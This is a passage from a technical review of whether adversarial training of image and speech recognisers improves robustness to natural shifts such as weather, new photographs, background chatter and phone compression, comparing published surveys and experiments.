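| Ordinary | below 70% | 57.9% | none |
| Standard adversarial (ℓ∞, 8/255) | below 70% | 54.0% | 10 gradient steps on the image |
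| AugMix | about 55% | 29.7% | several random image operations |
| Random draw (MDA) | 76.1% | 59.2% | one generated picture |
| Worst of ten draws (MRT) | 76.2% | 59.5% | ten generated pictures |
| Adversarial search (MAT) | 75.8% | 62.8% | 10 gradient steps through the generator |

Learning what snow and rain look like helped more than standard adversarial training, which did worse than ordinary training in heavy rain. The learned methods were also better calibrated, with an error of around 20% in the heaviest snow and rain, compared with more than 30% for the other methods.

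However, the comparison puts the standard methods at a disadvantage. The radius of 8/255 is much larger than the one that worked best in Kireev and colleagues' experiments. The researchers also left out random-noise augmentation and ran AugMix without its consistency term, which had made a large difference on ImageNet-100-C. In earlier work on the same generator, AugMix's accuracy was competitive or better under simple changes of brightness and contrast.

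The severity of the generated weather mattered more than whether it was chosen at random or by adversarial search. In the heaviest rain, networks trained on milder rain (severity 2) were more accurate than those trained at severity 5, with 66.1% against 59.2% for random draws and 70.2% against 62.8% for adversarial search. In snow, training at severity 5 was usually better in the worst conditions, so it would be hard to choose a severity without testing both.

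Training with adversarial search took the longest, followed by the worst of ten draws, a single random draw, standard adversarial training and ordinary training. The single random draw was slower than standard adversarial training probably because the classifier was tiny, so running the generator once took longer than attacking the classifier ten times. The order could change with a large classifier. Starting the adversarial search from a random draw or from the worst of ten gave no clear advantage in the heaviest weather.

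### Worst-case search compared with random draws

Most of these studies trained one network on random disturbances and another on the most harmful disturbances from the same family or a closely related one. The table gives accuracy on test disturbances that were not chosen to fool the network.

| Study | Test | Random | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rusak and colleagues | ImageNet-C without noise | 47.1% | 47.7% |
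| Wong and Kolter | CIFAR-10, known corruptions | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Wong and Kolter | CIFAR-10, new corruptions | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| Wong and Kolter | Changes of lighting | 41.5% | 41.7% |
| Robey and colleagues | Average of seven shifts in digits and signs | 68.5% | 64.2% |
| *From Snow to Rain* | Heaviest snow | 76.1% | 75.8% |
| *From Snow to Rain* | Heaviest rain, training on milder rain | 66.1% | 70.2% |

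In five of the seven rows, the difference is less than one point. The average for Robey and colleagues combines large differences in both directions. Adversarial search scored 16.5 points higher on dark and bright traffic signs, but 17 to 19 points lower on brightness and contrast changes in photographs of house numbers. Keeping the worst of several random draws was more reliable, with an average of 69.4%. Gradient search may perform poorly when the generator produces unrealistic pictures at extreme settings, because the classifier then trains on disturbances that never occur, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

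The strongest evidence for adversarial search comes from heavy rain, where it gave accuracy 4.1 points higher than random sampling (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 7.2, p = 0.016). This contradicts the paper's abstract, which describes random sampling as comparable "without incurring a statistically significant drop in performance". The other three tests, which covered accuracy in snow and calibration in both kinds of weather, found no significant difference. With four tests, one p-value of 0.016 is suggestive but not conclusive, especially as the researchers had used the test results to pick the best training severity for each method.

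The paper's overall ranking, which combines accuracy and calibration across all severities, gives some further support to gradient search. Methods that include it took the first four places. However, many of the differences between methods were small, and a ranking doesn't reflect their size.

Adversarial search during training makes a clearer difference when the test also looks for the worst case. Under attacks within their learned set of corruptions, Wong and Kolter measured 55.6% accuracy for training with adversarial search and 43.4% for training with random draws. For changes of lighting, the figures were 35.4% and 24.7%. These attacks stay within disturbances that the generator has learned from examples, so they are closer to a rare but possible condition than an arbitrary pixel attack is. Random draws are usually enough for an engineer who wants good average accuracy in snow, but adversarial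 search is easier to justify when the sign must remain readable under the worst combination of weather and light that the generator can produce.

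## Surveys of many trained image models under natural distribution shift

The training experiments used mostly artificial disturbances, and each study compared only a few networks. In a survey, researchers collect dozens or hundreds of trained networks, test each one on an ordinary test set and on photographs that differ from it in some natural way, and look for patterns in the scores. Most of the networks already exist, so a survey can cover far more than an experiment can, but the networks also differ in many ways besides their training method.

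On most real photographs, adversarially trained networks are less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. The main exception is pictures in an unusual style, such as paintings and cartoons.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. They needed to separate robustness from general accuracy, because a network that does well on ordinary photographs usually does well on shifted ones too. In their example, one network's accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary photographs to 75% on shifted ones, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the shifted photographs, but the first is more robust because it loses 5 points rather than 14.

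Effective robustness is a network's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that its score on ordinary data predicts. To get the prediction, Taori and colleagues plotted 78 networks trained on ImageNet without any robustness method. When they rescaled each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), the points lay close to a straight line. If a₁ is a network's accuracy on ordinary data, a₂ its accuracy on shifted data and β(a₁) the value on the line, effective robustness is

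$$\rho=a_2-\beta(a_1)$$

A second measure, relative robustness, is the change in a₂ compared with the same network trained without the method.

Suppose that ordinary networks with 76% accuracy on the standard test typically score 64% on new photographs, and that those with 66% typically score 53%. Adversarial training lowers one network's accuracy from 76% to 66% on the standard test and from 64% to 57% on the new photographs. Its effective robustness is +4 points (57 − 53), because it beats the typical ordinary network with the same standard accuracy. Its relative robustness is −7 points (57 − 64), so the ordinary version is still the better choice. A useful method has to score above zero on both measures.

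### New photographs and neighbouring video frames

Taori and colleagues used seven natural shifts of three kinds:

- **Newly collected pictures:** ImageNetV2, which repeats the collection of the original test set; ObjectNet, the household objects photographed from unusual angles; and single frames from two sets of videos, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.
- **Neighbouring frames:** the same two sets of videos, but an answer counts as correct only if the network is right on the chosen frame and on up to 20 similar frames around it.
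- **Selected failures:** ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

Most of these photographs differ from the training data in viewpoint, setting or choice of object, not because something disturbed the camera, so they test the broader claim about distribution shift better than they test the claim about natural noise. The neighbouring frames come closest to natural noise because only small changes separate them.

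Accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so the training method made little further difference. Adversarially trained networks did stand out on neighbouring video frames, where their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50s can be compared directly with an ordinary ResNet-50. Their effective robustness averaged 4.3 and 3.9 points, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7. Their accuracy fell less than expected between the single frame and its neighbours, but it started lower than the ordinary network's and usually ended lower too. This is striking because scoring a network on the worst of several similar frames is much like a weak attack, which favours adversarial training.

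The survey also includes only a few networks trained on random noise. On single frames from YTBB-Robust, ResNet-50s trained against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks both had an effective robustness of 6.4 points, but most adversarially trained versions were no more accurate than the ordinary network. A ResNet-50 trained with Gaussian noise had a lower effective robustness, 3.6 points, but was 4.0 points more accurate than the ordinary one. Training on JPEG-compressed pictures raised accuracy by 6.3 points. These gains did not appear consistently on the other natural shifts.

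ImageNet-A provides little evidence about adversarial training because its makers used a ResNet-50 to select the images. Networks less accurate than that ResNet-50 score close to chance, while the scores of more accurate networks rise rapidly with accuracy. Most adversarially trained networks are in the first group.

Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several of the shifts, but it was unreliable. One network trained with 300 million extra images reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.2.

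### Artificial corruptions as a predictor

Taori and colleagues also tested whether networks with high effective robustness to artificial disturbances had high effective robustness to natural shifts. The table gives the correlations between the two across networks trained with a robustness method or extra data. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
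|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between networks. The figures for video frames are higher, perhaps because they contain blur and compression that resemble the artificial corruptions.

The link is weak partly because robustness to corruptions is narrow. When Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on some corruptions, the networks usually improved on those but not on others. A new set of photographs differs from the old one in composition, lighting and types of object, and no filter or added noise reproduces most of those differences.

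Results on a few individual corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, predicted performance on the newly collected pictures better than the average across corruptions did. But training networks on brightness changes or blur did not give them substantial effective robustness on those pictures.

### The same designs with and without adversarial training

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents ARES-Bench, a survey of 55 ImageNet networks. It includes ordinary and adversarially trained versions of eleven designs, which makes it closer to a controlled experiment. The adversarially trained versions used an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

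The table shows four of the eleven. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional network, and Swin and ViT are vision transformers. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, and Stylized-ImageNet contains photographs repainted by a computer. The ImageNet-C column gives 100% minus the mean corruption error, so higher is better in every column.

| Network | Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C |
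|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 75.9% | 63.3% | 17.9% | 35.4% | 7.4% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 66.1% | 53.0% | 9.1% | 40.3% | 13.2% | 15.3% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Ordinary | 83.2% | 72.5% | 25.3% | 49.6% | 21.8% | 50.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Adversarial | 76.1% | 63.8% | 15.8% | 53.7% | 22.0% | 36.5% |
| Swin-S | Ordinary | 83.2% | 72.1% | 24.7% | 44.9% | 16.8% | 45.1% |
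| Swin-S | Adversarial | 75.8% | 63.3% | 15.3% | 52.5% | 21.1% | 37.1% |
| ViT-B | Ordinary | 75.8% | 61.6% | 13.2% | 32.8% | 10.9% | 34.3% |
| ViT-B | Adversarial | 73.4% | 60.4% | 12.7% | 50.7% | 22.2% | 36.6% |

All eleven designs lost accuracy on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet after adversarial training, and ten did worse on ImageNet-C. But all eleven improved on Stylized-ImageNet, and ten improved on ImageNet-R. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape than on texture. That would help with a cartoon of a dog, which keeps the dog's outline but not the texture of its fur. It would not help with a chair photographed from above.

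They also passed the test images through low-pass filters and found that adversarially trained networks needed less fine detail to recognise an object. This extends Yin and colleagues' frequency results to adversarially trained networks on ImageNet.

Comparing networks with similar clean accuracy gives a different picture. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 and an ordinary VGG19, a much older design, scored 72.4% and 72.2% on ImageNet:

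| Network | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, ordinary | 59.7% | 13.4% | 27.6% | 11.1% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial | 60.0% | 13.0% | 47.2% | 24.4% |

The adversarially trained network does about as well on new photographs as its clean accuracy predicts, and much better than predicted on renditions and corruptions. Its architecture may explain part of the advantage on corruptions, since the ordinary ViT-B scores 11 points higher on ImageNet-C than the ordinary ResNet-50 at the same clean accuracy. The advantage on renditions (ImageNet-R) is harder to explain by architecture, because at about 76% clean accuracy, the two ordinary networks in the larger table score 33% and 35%, while the two adversarially trained ones score 53% and 54%.

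The match on ObjectNet conflicts with the results of Moayeri and colleagues. They found that adversarially trained networks lose more accuracy on ObjectNet than their clean accuracy would explain, and attributed this to spurious features. The results may differ because an older design such as VGG19 is a weaker baseline than the ones they used.

Taori and colleagues had already found that renditions were an exception. One network, which combined adversarial training with extra layers that filter noise out of the internal features, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. DeepAugment combined with AugMix reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points. The gain seems to require a fairly large perturbation radius, since Kireev and colleagues' ℓ2 network, whose radius was tuned on corruptions, did no better on artworks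 than an ordinary network.

ViT-B was also unusual because its average over the survey's ten test sets rose with adversarial training, from 35.8% to 39.1%. Liu and colleagues think the attacked images served as extra training data, which vision transformers need more than convolutional networks do. Two other methods raised the same average more. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of 14 million images, raised it to 51.9%, and a method that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures raised it to 48.1%.

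### Accuracy and resistance to attack under shift

It is easy to confuse whether an adversarially trained network still classifies shifted pictures correctly with whether it still resists attacks that start from shifted pictures. An engineer worried about fog needs to know the first, and also the second if someone might attack the network on a foggy day.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, tested robust networks trained on CIFAR-10 from their public leaderboard and downloadable collection. They used the common corruptions, CIFAR-10.1 (a new test set collected like the original) and CINIC-10, whose pictures come from another source. Networks that resisted attacks better on ordinary images were generally more accurate on all three shifted sets, and also resisted attacks better there. On the corruptions, adversarially trained networks, especially those trained against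 ℓ2 attacks, tended to be clearly more accurate than ordinary ones.

The trend among the robust networks does not show that resisting attacks caused the higher accuracy. Croce and colleagues note that networks that resist attacks better often have higher clean accuracy too, and that extra training data improves both. According to the website of a later survey, OODRobustBench, the trend also rests on only 39 networks, all ResNets or a wider variant.

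That later survey, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), covers 706 networks, 187 from earlier work and the rest trained for the survey. Its 23 dataset shifts are the fifteen common corruptions and eight natural test sets, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The overall score gives equal weight to the corruptions and the natural sets. The table shows CIFAR-10 results, with attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

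| Network | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, shifted images | Accuracy under attack, ordinary images | Accuracy under attack, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, the most attack-resistant | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| FBF, a fast form of adversarial training | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |
| ResNet-18 with standard PGD training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| ResNet-18 from Kireev and colleagues | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
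| CARD-Deck, built for corruptions | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

**Accuracy.** The three networks trained to resist attacks lose 17 to 19 points of accuracy under shift. The two built for corruptions lose 13 or 14 points and finish with the highest accuracy, but they have almost no resistance to attacks of this size. Of the two networks that share the ResNet-18 design, the one with no resistance to attack is 16 points more accurate on shifted images. Kireev and colleagues' methods use much smaller perturbations, so this compares two kinds of training, not training with and without attacks.

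For most shifts, a network's accuracy on ordinary images closely predicted its accuracy on shifted ones. With Gaussian and shot noise, the two were almost unrelated among normally trained networks, but among adversarially trained ones, accuracy on ordinary images explained around 80% of the variation in accuracy on noisy images. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute this stronger link to adversarial training making noise less damaging, so that networks differ less in how they cope with it. An engineer could use accuracy on ordinary images to rank adversarially trained networks for noisy conditions without testing each one on noise, but would still need to compare them with a normally trained network to know whether adversarial training had helped.

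On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 points for networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks and 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks. On ImageNet, it fell by an average of 27 points. For the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, fog lowered accuracy under attack by 30 points and low contrast lowered it by 32.

The losses under noise were usually smaller, with some exceptions. One adversarial method, HAT, lost 46 points of accuracy under attack when the images also contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9 points.

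Li, Wang and colleagues describe diminishing returns because the most resistant networks lose the most points under shift. In the table, BDM loses 26 points and FBF loses 18. But BDM loses a smaller share of its original resistance, keeping 63% while FBF keeps 58%. BDM also remains far more resistant than FBF on shifted images, so improving resistance on ordinary images is still worthwhile.

They also extended the trend lines to a hypothetical network that resists every attack on ordinary images. Its predicted accuracy under attack on shifted images is 66% for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks and 43% for ImageNet. On foggy ImageNet images, accuracy under attack would rise by about one point for every ten points gained on ordinary images. These upper limits assume that the trends stay linear well beyond the range of existing networks. The best ImageNet network in Liu and colleagues' survey classified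 62.3% of ordinary images correctly under attacks of the same radius.

Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images did not predict resistance to attack on shifted images, nor did resistance on ordinary images predict accuracy on shifted ones, so accuracy and resistance need to be tested separately.

### Vision-language and fine-tuned models

Many practitioners now start from a large network that someone else trained and adapt it to their own task. Some of these networks are vision-language models, such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learn by matching pictures to captions from the internet.

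Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, measured how much of its ImageNet accuracy each network keeps under distribution shift. Their natural shifts include sketches and unusual views, and their artificial shifts include noise, blur and computer-generated style changes.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Share kept, natural shifts | Share kept, artificial shifts |
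|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L-14) | 75.5% | 93.8% | 67.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million extra images | 88.3% | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-34, ordinary | 73.3% | 42.3% | 47.1% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training with random noise | 44.3% | 38.8% | 64.7% |

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 keeps more of its accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-34 under artificial shifts and slightly less under natural ones. However, this comparison relies on a single adversarially trained network whose accuracy was very low even without any shift. CLIP, which was not trained on attacks, does far better on natural shifts. Its training images are so varied that they may have included sketches and odd viewpoints, so its high score may come more from having seen similar images than from a general ability to cope with change.

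Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, found evidence for this. When they adapted CLIP to new tasks, it often reached near-perfect accuracy on ordinary test data. But a mild disturbance of a kind rare in its original training data could reduce its accuracy disproportionately compared with networks trained from scratch. Further training on that kind of disturbance made CLIP more robust in general.

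Liu and colleagues adversarially trained two ViT-B models, one from scratch and one starting from CLIP's image network. The model that started from CLIP was less accurate on clean images (69.0% against 74.7%) and under attack (42.8% against 49.7%). They concluded that the training had largely rebuilt the network, so it lost the benefit of what CLIP had learned. They did not report how the model that started from CLIP handled natural shifts.

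In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) produced 231 fine-tuned models from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, using seven methods that ranged from updating every weight to updating only the final layer. At intervals during fine-tuning, they measured accuracy on ordinary images and under PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. For natural shift they used DomainNet, which shows the same kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, clip art and quick drawings. They fine-tuned on one style and tested on the others.

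Resistance to attack and accuracy under shift changed differently during training. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% after 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy reached about 90%. On DomainNet, accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose along with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off, declining only slightly at the end. Updating every weight gave the highest average accuracy on unfamiliar styles (73%), and updating only the final layer gave the lowest (61%).

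So a network can lose more than half its resistance to attack during training while a similar network keeps nearly all its accuracy on new styles. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two kinds of robustness generally rise and fall together. However, this is not a direct test of adversarial training, because all 231 models were trained on unattacked images. The two measurements also come from different datasets.

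Gao and colleagues' 2026 experiment with a fine-tuned vision transformer did not use attacked images either, so neither study shows how adversarial fine-tuning would affect robustness to natural shifts.

### Differences between the networks

Effective robustness corrects only for clean accuracy, but the networks in a survey also differ in size, design, training data and augmentation. In *OODRobustBench*, for example, BDM is a much larger network than the ResNet-18 with standard PGD training, so its 11-point lead in accuracy on shifted images cannot be credited to a better form of adversarial training alone. The correction also depends on which networks set the baseline. An adversarially trained network with 66% clean accuracy may be a modern design, while the ordinary networks with the same accuracy are mostly old or small.

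The perturbation radius is a more serious problem for judging transfer. Most of these networks come from research on attacks, which usually uses a radius several times the one that worked best for corruptions in Kireev and colleagues' experiments. Two ResNet-152s in Liu and colleagues' survey give some idea of the effect. One was trained at 4/255 and the other, which also had the noise-filtering layers, at 16/255. The one trained at 16/255 was less accurate on all seven shifted test sets, with 8.0% against 13.0% on ObjectNet and 43.5% against 47.2% on ImageNet-R.

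A large radius may also worsen calibration. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, Croce and colleagues found an average calibration error of 21% for networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, mostly because the networks were underconfident. An ordinary network had an error of 4%, about the same as Kireev and colleagues' network after ℓ2 training at a small radius. The surveys' poor results are therefore good evidence about networks built for security, but weaker evidence about adversarial training tuned for natural conditions.

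Most surveys also test each natural shift at a single strength, and the ranking of methods can change when the shift is slightly stronger. Li, Hong and colleagues showed this with small networks trained on handwritten digits. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.32, a method called CAD reached 94.1% accuracy and Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, reached 93.2%. At σ = 0.40, CAD fell to 78.7% and Mixup to 84.1%. With a larger network, both methods did worse than ordinary training at σ = 0.32. The experiments did not include adversarial training, but its rank in a survey could also depend on the strength of the shift and the size of the network.

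## Experiments with speech and recorded sound

Researchers have run far fewer transfer experiments on sound than on images, but the results are somewhat more favourable to adversarial training. It reduced errors on noisy speech and on outdoor recordings of birds, usually by a modest amount. The cause of these gains is harder to tell, because most studies changed several parts of training at once and only one compared attacks with random perturbations of the same size.

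### Where the perturbation is applied

An attack on an image usually changes its pixels. Attacks on sound can act at several points, because a recogniser transforms the recording more than once before it outputs words:

- **The waveform** is the list of air-pressure values in the recording, usually 16,000 a second for speech.
- **The spectrogram, or acoustic features,** gives the energy in several dozen frequency bands, one short frame at a time. The common log-Mel version spaces the bands to match human hearing and takes the logarithm of each energy.
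- **Internal representations** are values that the network computes from the features, such as a code for phonemes, the basic sounds of a language.

A small adversarial change to a waveform is much quieter than most natural noise. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested speech recognisers with attacks at a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 decibels, so the perturbation had about 1/500 of the speech's power. The perturbation sounds like a faint, steady hiss, audible mainly in the pauses between words. They also tested background chatter at 15 decibels, which has about 16 times as much power as the attack and varies with the syllables of the people talking.

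In a log-Mel spectrogram, added noise has a different effect on loud and quiet sounds. If speech has power S in one band and background noise has power N, the two powers roughly add, and the logged value becomes

$$\log(S+N)=\log S+\log\left(1+\frac{N}{S}\right)$$

The traffic raises the logged value by only 0.01 where the speech is a hundred times as strong as the traffic, but by 4.6 where the traffic is a hundred times as strong as the speech. An ℓ∞ attack can change every value by up to the same small amount, so it covers the first case but not the second. It also covers slight differences between microphones, because a microphone that weakens a band multiplies S by a constant, which shifts the band's logged value by the same amount throughout the recording.

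A competing voice occupies the same frequency bands as the speaker's. An echo mixes each moment of sound with earlier ones. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) notes that an echo can carry part of a word past the stretch of audio that the experimenters masked. In its tests, random noise at 10 decibels had little effect on the overall word error rate of current recognisers, but strong echo raised it for some of them.

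Robustness at one of these points need not extend to another. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. Their word error rates were 8% to 10% under projected gradient descent attacks on the waveform, compared with 61% for the original model. The adversarially trained versions had error rates of 67% to 71% when a learned representation of the speech was changed and then converted back into sound.

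### Adversarial examples for noisy speech

Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, perturbed the acoustic features fed to a speech recogniser. Its convolutional network took eleven frames at a time as input, about a tenth of a second of sound, and estimated which small unit of speech they contained. A separate language model helped turn those estimates into words.

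For each batch, the researchers updated the network on the original features, used the fast gradient sign method to move every feature up or down by ε, and then updated the network again on the attacked features with the same labels. The windows of eleven frames overlap, and the method attacks each one separately, so it can change the same moment of sound differently in different windows, which would not happen in a real recording.

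The first test used Aurora-4, a collection of newspaper sentences read aloud. Its training data already included six kinds of added noise and recordings made with a second microphone, so any gain from adversarial examples came on top of ordinary noise augmentation. But the experiment is not a strict test of transfer, because the network had trained on disturbances of the same general kind.

Sun and colleagues also tried teacher/student training. They trained a teacher network on clean speech, then trained a student on noisy versions of the same sentences. The student had to match both the correct labels and the teacher's output for the clean version. The table shows word error rates. The average gives more weight to the two noisy sets, which have six times as many sentences as the others.

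| Training | Clean | Noise | Microphone distortion | Noise and microphone distortion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.21% | 6.08% | 6.41% | 18.11% | 11.05% |
| Adversarial examples | 3.51% | 5.84% | 5.79% | 14.75% | 9.49% |
| Teacher/student | 2.86% | 5.49% | 5.25% | 15.80% | 9.70% |
| Teacher/student and random perturbations | 3.62% | 5.69% | 5.60% | 14.89% | 9.48% |
| Teacher/student and adversarial examples | 3.08% | 5.42% | 4.89% | 13.09% | 8.50% |

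The paper's headline result, a 23% relative reduction in word error rate from 11.05% to 8.50%, comes from combining both methods. Adversarial examples alone reduced the rate by 14.1%, and teacher/student training alone by 12.2%. More than nine tenths of the gain from adversarial examples alone came from speech with both noise and microphone distortion. On speech with noise but no microphone distortion, the rate fell only from 6.08% to 5.84%, and on clean speech it rose slightly.

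The random perturbations are the most useful control. Like the adversarial examples, they moved every feature by exactly ε, and the network trained on the same amount of data, but the signs were chosen at random. Adding them to teacher/student training lowered the average by 0.22 points, while adding adversarial examples lowered it by 1.20. Searching for harmful directions therefore seems to have helped beyond what random changes of the same size achieved.

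However, the comparison may favour the adversarial examples. Sun and colleagues chose ε = 0.3 by testing adversarial examples on a development set, and they report results for random perturbations only at that size. In the image experiments, random noise worked best when it was much larger than the best adversarial perturbations, so a stronger random perturbation might have narrowed the gap.

The second test, CHiME-4, used speech recorded on a tablet in buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and streets, and clean speech mixed with noise from the same kinds of places. Training with adversarial examples (ε = 0.1) lowered the word error rate from 30.55% to 28.82% on the real recordings and from 26.57% to 25.16% on the simulated ones. These are relative reductions of 5.7% and 5.3%, much smaller than on Aurora-4.

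The error rate fell in all four real settings, most on the bus (from 43.95% to 41.00%) and least in the street (from 18.68% to 18.23%). The similar gains on real and simulated noise are encouraging, since gains on artificially corrupted images often failed to carry over to new photographs. But the CHiME-4 training data included all four settings, and this test had no random control.

### Perturbing a phoneme representation

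In *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pre-trained recogniser, SpeechLM, on 100 hours of audiobooks. They tested a harder kind of generalisation by evaluating it on eight other collections, including meetings, talks, financial calls and the noisy speech of CHiME-4.

Their method, WAPAT, attacks the recogniser's phoneme representation. It also uses WavAugment, a set of random changes to the waveform such as added noise, echo, altered pitch and silenced sections. Each training step works as follows:

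1. Compute the phoneme representations of the original recording and of a randomly altered copy.
2. Find a small change to the original's representation that raises the recogniser's loss. A second term in the attack compares the recogniser's predictions for perturbed versions of the original and the copy.
3. Update the recogniser on the attacked representation of the original.

The altered copy only guides the attack. The weight update doesn't use it directly.

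Without adversarial training, the average word error rate over the eight collections was 36.47%. Attacking phonemes without guidance from WavAugment reduced it to 35.18%, ordinary training with WavAugment to 34.18%, and WAPAT to 32.58%. Random alterations helped more than phoneme attacks alone, but combining the two in WAPAT worked best. Kireev and colleagues found the same pattern when they added adversarial perturbations to AugMix for images. On audiobooks, the error rate stayed at 3.3% with WAPAT.

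As with images, increasing the perturbation radius eventually reduced the benefit. The average was 34.42% at a radius of 0.005, 32.58% at 0.01 and 33.24% at 0.015.

Qi and colleagues also tested Sun and colleagues' method, along with SpecAugment, which hides random parts of the spectrogram, and DEMUCS, which removes noise before recognition. Some of the averages they report do not match their results for the eight collections, so the table also gives averages recomputed from those results.

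| Method | CHiME-4 | Reported average | Recomputed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecAugment | 45.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
| WavAugment | 35.7% | 34.2% | 34.0% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 46.1% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
| DEMUCS | 33.6% | 35.3% | 35.5% |
| WAPAT | 32.7% | 32.6% | 32.6% |

WAPAT comes first on both averages, but its lead over Sun and colleagues' method shrinks from 3.7 points to 2.4. We can't check the figures for no adversarial training and for phoneme attacks alone in the same way, because they have no breakdown.

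On CHiME-4, WavAugment did about 10 points better than Sun and colleagues' method, and WAPAT improved on WavAugment by another 3. WavAugment includes recorded background noise, so a recogniser trained on such noise had a large advantage. Sun and colleagues' method did no better than SpecAugment, although it had helped on the same benchmark in 2018. The two experiments differ in important ways. The 2018 network was trained on noisy speech from CHiME-4 itself, and Qi and colleagues describe their version of the method as an attack on the waveform, whereas the original perturbed acoustic features.

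WAPAT's lead over WavAugment is the best evidence that the attack itself helped. But the paper did not test random perturbations of the phoneme representation, so it is unclear whether WAPAT needs a worst-case search.

### Current speech recognisers

Most recent work on adversarial training for speech is about security and does not test natural noise, but Nafez and colleagues do test it. Their method, TransferBreaker, protects a recogniser fine-tuned from a public model. It trains the recogniser on clean speech and on waveform attacks computed using the public model, and it keeps the recogniser's internal representation of attacked speech close to the public model's representation of the clean version.

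Results reported in October 2026 cover three speech recognisers fine-tuned on Polish. The natural disturbances were background chatter at 15 decibels and compression with AMR-NB, a format used for phone calls. The figures are word error rates.

| Recogniser | Fine-tuning | Clean | Chatter | Phone compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Medium | Ordinary | 9.6% | 12.9% | 17.8% |
| Whisper-Medium | TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 13.2% | 15.6% |
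| wav2vec 2.0 | Ordinary | 12.2% | 22.6% | 29.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | TransferBreaker | 16.8% | 20.7% | 25.1% |
| MMS-1B | Ordinary | 8.9% | 15.6% | 20.1% |
| MMS-1B | TransferBreaker | 10.7% | 14.1% | 17.2% |

TransferBreaker lowered the error rate in five of the six disturbed conditions. Its adversarial training included neither disturbance, so this improvement is closer to transfer than the gain on Aurora-4 was. Phone compression is especially interesting because it isn't simply added noise.

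But in five of the six comparisons, the recogniser lost more on clean speech than it gained on disturbed speech. For example, wav2vec 2.0 lost 4.6 points on clean speech and gained 1.9 in chatter. Nafez and colleagues emphasise that TransferBreaker's error rates rose less when they added the disturbance, but this is partly because its error rates on clean speech were already higher. With Whisper-Medium, the error rate rose by only 1.2 points in chatter, compared with 3.3 after ordinary fine-tuning, but still ended slightly higher.

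The TransferBreaker experiments did not include a recogniser fine-tuned with noise. This is a serious omission because each pass through the training data took about twelve times as long with TransferBreaker as with ordinary fine-tuning. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) shows that adding noise during fine-tuning can work well for the same family of recognisers. It added everyday background sounds while fine-tuning Whisper on Javanese and Sundanese, then tested with kinds of sound left out of training. In very noisy speech, this lowered the error rate of Whisper Large-v3 from 79.9% to 41.4%. The languages and noise levels are too different for a direct comparison with TransferBreaker, but noise augmentation is the obvious baseline.

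### Bird recordings in the field

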